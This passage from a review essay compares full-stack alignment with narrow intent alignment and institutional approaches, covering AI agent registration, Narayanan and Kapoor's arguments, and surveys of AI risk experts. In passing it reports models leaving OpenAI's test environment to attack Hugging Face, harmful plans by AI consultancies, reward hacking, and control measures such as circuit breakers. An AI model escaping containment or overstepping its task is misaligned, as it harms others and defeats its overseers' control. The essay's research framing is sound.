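| Laukkonen and colleagues | A package of norms for a model | Making models easy to adapt | Deciding who writes, audits and enforces it |
| Sarkar and Faik | An organisation's choices of training data, rating rules and principles | Documenting how they shape the model | Finding out which interests and assumptions led to them |
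| Hadfield and Koh | An AI agent's registered identity and record | Making both hard to fake or erase | Deciding who answers for the agent |

Koh and Sarkar also contributed to the full-stack paper, as did Matija Franklin, who worked on *Positive Alignment*. Their agreement that joint work is needed is therefore not independent support for full-stack alignment.

### Many sets of norms

Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to actively help people live well, not only avoid harm. They explicitly endorse full-stack alignment, but they think a central attempt to define a good life would end in paternalism or authoritarianism, because too much of the relevant knowledge is local and personal. They therefore favour a "polycentric" system with many legitimate centres of authority. For example, a parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and an online community could choose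 how strict its AI agents should be. Communities could copy and modify a package, or switch to another.

Governments would set broad goals and license private regulators to enforce them. Auditors would check whether a model really upheld the values in its package. Laukkonen and colleagues say that few such arrangements have been tried at scale. One partial precedent is a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, in which a demographically representative group of 1,000 people helped draft principles for a model. The resulting model showed less social bias and did equally well on benchmarks. Edelman and colleagues think less highly of the principles, which included "The AI should be fun".

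Choice gives suppliers a reason to offer packages that buyers like, but much less reason to protect anyone else, since a firm with aggressive sales staff could buy one that matches their behaviour. Private regulators might also compete for developers' business by being lenient, unless the government checked their work. The freedom to leave doesn't help when people must decide something together, as the three neighbours did with their empty plot.

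### Why developers choose the values they do

Reforming how developers choose values requires knowing what drives those choices. A developer decides who rates a model's answers, what instructions the raters receive and how to settle their disagreements. Sarkar and Faik explain such decisions through institutional logics, which are shared assumptions about what is reasonable and legitimate. For example, profit can justify a decision in a market logic, and expertise can justify one in a professional logic.

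One proposed method has five parts. An analyst identifies the logics behind an organisation's decisions and works out how they relate. The analyst then examines how the AI system may disrupt the field that uses it and how outside pressure changes the organisation's decisions. Finally, the analyst traces which harms are likely to follow.

The most useful distinction is between "hybrid" and "hijacked" relationships in organisations that claim to follow more than one logic. In a hybrid, both logics guide decisions. In a hijacked relationship, an organisation might talk about ethics but decide according to profit. To tell them apart, Sarkar and Faik suggest checking whether the second logic lasts, whether it affects core practices, and whether the organisation has a credible way to settle conflicts between the two.

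Sarkar and Faik apply the method only to an invented university that buys an AI tutoring system. The university publicly says the system will complement human tutors, while its internal plans mention savings on graduate students' labour. Sarkar and Faik nevertheless classify the relationship between professional and market logics as a hybrid, partly because the university has signed a long contract. The contract shows that the purchase will last, but not that teaching standards will continue to guide it, so another analyst could reasonably call the relationship hijacked.

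Real developers would be harder to study because outsiders rarely see internal plans. Anthropic's safety pledge would be a hard test because it influenced the company's work before Anthropic withdrew it. Even a correct diagnosis would not give a developer a reason to change, but regulators or journalists could use it to ask better questions.

### Giving AI agents a legal identity

Hadfield and Koh start from the problem that nobody can fully specify an AI agent's objective, and ask how this affects markets. Suppose AI agents shop for millions of people and sometimes buy the wrong thing. If their mistakes are independent and unbiased, they roughly cancel out in a large market. But if flaws in their objectives lead them all to favour the same online marketplace, prices will stop reflecting what people want.

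People who negotiate through AI agents may each choose an agent less willing to compromise than they are, because a tough negotiator gets a better deal. If everyone does this, they may fail to reach agreements that would have benefited both sides. This could happen even if each agent followed its instructions perfectly, so the remedy would have to change the rules of negotiation or limit which agents people may use.

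Market participants also need to know who is responsible for a deal. AI agents have no registration system comparable to those that give people a legal identity. Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity had to be invented for people too. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames partly to collect taxes, and in ancient Athens only registered citizens could own land or enforce contracts in court.

One option is to register each agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything it does. This would give the owner a strong reason to be careful, but courts seldom hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent. An owner who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may not be able to foresee how it will try to do so. The alternative is to treat the agent somewhat like a corporation, with its own assets that a court can seize. That would help compensate victims,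 but like the fines in the Cournot experiment, it would deter the agent only if the agent's objective penalized losing money.

Registration also makes it possible to record an agent's conduct, so that others can refuse to deal with one that cheats. Hadfield and Koh warn that permanent records may lead everyone to crowd towards a few agents with long, favourable histories and ignore good newcomers. Records that agents can falsify may be worse. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Pei (2025) in which cooperation always breaks down if long-lived participants can manipulate their records.

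The chapter surveys open questions and doesn't test any of these arrangements, but it identifies a task that neither field can finish alone. A court cannot hold an agent responsible for its past actions if a copy can start again under a new name, so engineers have to make agents' identities reliable. But engineers cannot decide on their own whether a retrained model should inherit the old one's debts.

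## The case for separate work, and what surveys of researchers show

Some people who take both problems seriously would rather keep the work on them separate. Some want to solve the technical problem first, some want to start with institutions, and others would let each field use its own methods and coordinate only on a few agreed points. For example, a register of AI agents would require engineers and lawyers to agree on what counts as the same agent, but they would not need to share a model of human values, as they would under full-stack alignment.

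### Technical work first

Paul Christiano deliberately defined alignment narrowly, as an AI trying to do what its operator wants. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property "intent alignment". He has compared an AI with this property to a human assistant who is trying his hardest to help. If the assistant buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them, and she prefers oranges, he has made a mistake but is still aligned with her.

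This definition leaves out what the employer ought to want and how her purchases affect anyone else. Researchers can therefore study whether a system is trying to help its operator without first settling any political question. When Christiano set out the definition in 2018, he wrote that broader definitions include many problems that are much less urgent and probably need totally different techniques.

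The argument for doing this work first is that good institutions depend on it, since they apply most rules to an AI system through its operator. For example, a court cannot stop a bank's trading software if the bank cannot. Christiano said on the AXRP podcast that the worst possible failure of alignment would be nearly as bad as a barren Earth. He also said that AI could go badly in other ways. In a talk, he described how the parts of alignment research fit together and how they relate to "the broader project of making AI go well".

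One objection, familiar from the debate over gradual disempowerment, is that obedient AI strengthens whoever controls it. The order in which the two problems are solved also matters. The company in the tax example had a reason to oppose the tax once it had repaired its AI, and people who already command obedient AI might likewise be able to block any limit on its use.

Defenders of technical work can reply that disobedient AI is a poor safeguard, because if a dictator cannot direct his AI systems, the voters who replace him may not be able to either. They can add that researchers can work on institutions at the same time. This reply is a good reason not to leave AI unreliable, but it no longer supports doing technical work first. Christiano moved in this direction. When critics said his definition of alignment made the problems it omitted look unimportant, he agreed that a definition should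 not set research priorities. He added that it wasn't obvious that alignment mattered more than those problems, and that he mainly wanted to be able to discuss it separately.

### Institutions first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model. They think developers and policymakers expect too much from the model itself.

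One of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening harmful links. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harmful content is on the linked web page, which isn't shown to the model writing the email, so the model could avoid helping phishers only by refusing to write any emails. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites can be used to check the link, and Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences like these.

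Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers have little reason to look hard for this kind of misuse. A company that finds its model producing forbidden text can train the model to stop. But if it finds that the model makes a whole hacking operation easier, it may be unable to prevent this, and would then have to admit to knowingly releasing a model that helps attackers. They therefore want outsiders to lead the testing.

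The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* extends the argument to other risks. It treats AI as a technology "akin to electricity", as the Berkman Klein Center (2025) puts it. The paper argues that competition has long made companies careless, with examples from clothing factories, steamboats, mines and meatpacking. Companies neglected safety because other people bore much of the cost, and this ended once regulation made the companies bear it.

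Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader in safety and did well commercially. Cruise lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety practices helped cause these results, though four companies, including Tesla, are too few to prove it. Their counterexample is social media, where companies raced to make their feeds depend more on recommendations and neither customers nor regulators stopped them. A crash is easy to trace to a car, but people still disagree about which social harms feeds cause. Institutions may therefore work well for some uses of AI and badly for others.

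The phishing argument assumes a human attacker who hides his purpose, but misaligned AI can cause harm without an attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor say their 2024 essay is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their later claim that control is enough without alignment. Control here means limiting and monitoring what a system can do, whatever it is trying to do. The AI Futures Project also objects to treating some risks as "speculative" and giving them low priority.

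Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defences outside the model work against misaligned systems as well as criminals. Operators can give a system access only to what it needs, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. None of this requires knowing the system's motives. But OpenAI's test environment was a defence of this kind, and it did not contain the models that attacked Hugging Face. Better control might have stopped them, but models that respected the limits of their task would not have tried to leave, so the incident supports working on both control and alignment.

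Institutions also have to be competent. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan defend resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully, and schools and hospitals could get help finding faults in their software. These measures need many agencies and private bodies to cooperate, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has been bad at organising this. They still prefer resilience to restricting access to powerful models, which they think would gain at most a few months before equally capable models become widely available.

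### A division of labour

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the 2024 essay, rejects any general rule about where safety work belongs. It argues that some measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that choosing well takes skill. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. For instance, they want models themselves to refuse to produce sexual images of children, because such images are harmful however they are used.

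If the measures belong in different places, different people can work on them.

| | Objective specification | Institutional alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Main skills | Machine learning, software engineering | Law, economics, public administration |
| Time needed to try a change | Often days or months | Often years |
| Test of success | The system does what its specification requires, even in new situations | People are better off, including those outside the company |

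The fields would still need to meet at certain points, such as behaviour specifications, audits and liability, but none of these requires a lawyer to know how to train a model. Outsiders can read a behaviour specification to learn what a developer intends, and engineers can test a system against it. An audit compares a system's behaviour with a stated standard. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, as the tax did in the earlier example.

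Separate tests also make failure easier to recognise. If "aligned" meant good for society as a whole, developers would struggle to design a test that a model could clearly fail, because people would disagree about the results and many effects would take years to appear. A company could then call almost any product aligned. A single unauthorised payment, however, would disprove the narrower claim that a model never sends money without the account holder's approval. A commenter on the forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* illustrates the value of a standard with a metal rod in a car. The rod is equally safe with or without a standard, but the commenter thinks it would be unwise to use it without one.

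Supporters of a wider definition can answer that societies often turn vague goals into specific tests, as when "clean air" becomes a limit on each pollutant. Both definitions have to be tested through behaviour, which is hard for the narrow one too because it concerns what a system is trying to do. An assistant who buys the wrong apples may have misjudged his employer's taste, or he may be taking a commission from the seller, and the purchase looks the same either way. Christiano himself called his definition imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply a word such as "motive" to an AI system.

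The main weakness of dividing the work is that problems can fall between the fields. Testing one model at a time would not have revealed the harmful plans of the Opus 4.1 consultancies, nor would a regulator have found them by reading only the client's instructions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call for much closer cooperation for this kind of reason. They propose shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model both to resist misuse and to treat different groups fairly, and conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. A defender of specialisation could accept the benchmark but reject the requirement to co-author papers. A new test can often cover a gap once somebody notices it, but specialists may take longer to notice it.

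Much of this debate consists of arguments that one kind of work is necessary, which doesn't show that it should come first. Suppose a good outcome requires both controllable AI and adequate institutions, and that these have independent chances of 80 and 50 per cent. The chance of getting both is then 40 per cent. Adding five points to the chance of controllable AI raises this to 42.5 per cent, while adding them to the chance of adequate institutions raises it to 44 per cent. Technical work would still be the better choice if the same effort gained twice as many points there. Setting priorities therefore requires knowing how likely each kind of work is to fail and how much additional effort would help.

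### What AI risk experts worry about

Expert surveys provide some evidence about the chance of failure. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

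The researchers invited people from a database of conference participants, authors and professional contacts, along with colleagues those people suggested. Of the 826 people invited, 163 took part. Others joined through a public form or professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. People who volunteer for such a survey may worry about AI more than their colleagues do. Europe and North America accounted for 79 per cent of the sample.

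For each risk in their area of expertise, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparably serious, such as permanent authoritarian rule. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. Each expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most.

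| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with precautions | Experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | Outside the five most common choices |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | Outside the five most common choices |

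Dangerous capabilities, competition and weapons tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5, followed by concentration of power at 3.47 and then false information. Misalignment was not in the top five, and neither were multi-agent risks, such as collusion between AI systems or failures that spread from one to another. But experts gave every risk in the survey at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, even with precautions.

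These results don't clearly favour either technical or institutional work. The dangerous capabilities category isn't purely technical, because it includes criminals who misuse a model as well as models that act on their own. Concentration of power is more clearly institutional, and its high ranking gives some support to the worry about obedient AI. But its margin of error, from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent, includes the estimates for all the other risks in the table. Each expert also rated only risks in familiar areas, so different people rated different risks.

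The estimated chance of catastrophe from competition falls by more than half between business as usual and precautions, the largest proportional drop. For concentration of power it falls by about two fifths. These drops may not show how much effort would help, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately didn't specify the precautions, so experts may have imagined different ones. They also didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so an expert who feared misalignment most could still have thought a new liability law was the best use of the next million dollars.

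The questions about responsibility bear more directly on the choice between the two kinds of work. On nearly all the risks, experts rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible, and on most they gave governments, regulators and standards bodies the same rating. They rated users and the public as the most vulnerable but much less responsible. Few of these experts seem to think that either developers or governments could leave the problem to the other. Their answers are compatible with the two groups cooperating closely or working separately.

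### Who writes papers together

Roytburg and Miller studied what researchers publish rather than what they say. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They counted topics such as reward hacking and loss of control as safety, and topics such as bias, accountability and transparency as ethics. Classified by keyword, 45 per cent of the selected papers were purely about safety, 46 per cent were purely about ethics and 9 per cent covered both.

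Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. They attribute the division partly to complaints that safety research diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms, and that calls for justice in ethics research are often too vague to guide an engineer.

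The way Roytburg and Miller labelled authors exaggerates the separation. An author's label depends on their papers, so writing a paper together makes two people's labels more alike. If two people have written only with each other, their labels must match. Somebody with only safety papers can never have a co-author with only ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to count as safety for one and ethics for the other. Every collaboration across the divide must therefore involve someone with a mixed record. Such people made up 51 per cent of the authors in the network, which is hard to reconcile with two closed communities. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this doesn't remove the problem, because shuffled labels no longer depend on the authors' papers.

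Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the safety and ethics fields depends on a few individuals. Two researchers who have never worked together may still be linked through a chain of co-authors, and the 1 per cent of authors with the most collaborators, about 46 people, appeared on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when the researchers' field labels were shuffled at random, so most of this concentration arises because a few people write with a great many others. Chains of up to five steps connected only 16.9 per cent of pairs from different fields, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random, which is better evidence of a divide.

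The division between safety and ethics research only partly matches the one between specifying objectives and aligning institutions. Much ethics research is technical, such as measuring bias in a model, and many economists and lawyers who study institutions publish outside these twelve conferences. Co-authorship data also don't show when researchers read and use each other's work. Engineers who design brakes and lawyers who draft traffic laws can both make roads safer, though they seldom write papers together.

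A map of collaborations doesn't measure results, so it can't show whether more joint work would help. One test would be to give the same AI products to mixed teams of engineers and lawyers and to separate teams of each, with the same total budget for both arrangements, then compare how many serious problems each arrangement found and fixed.
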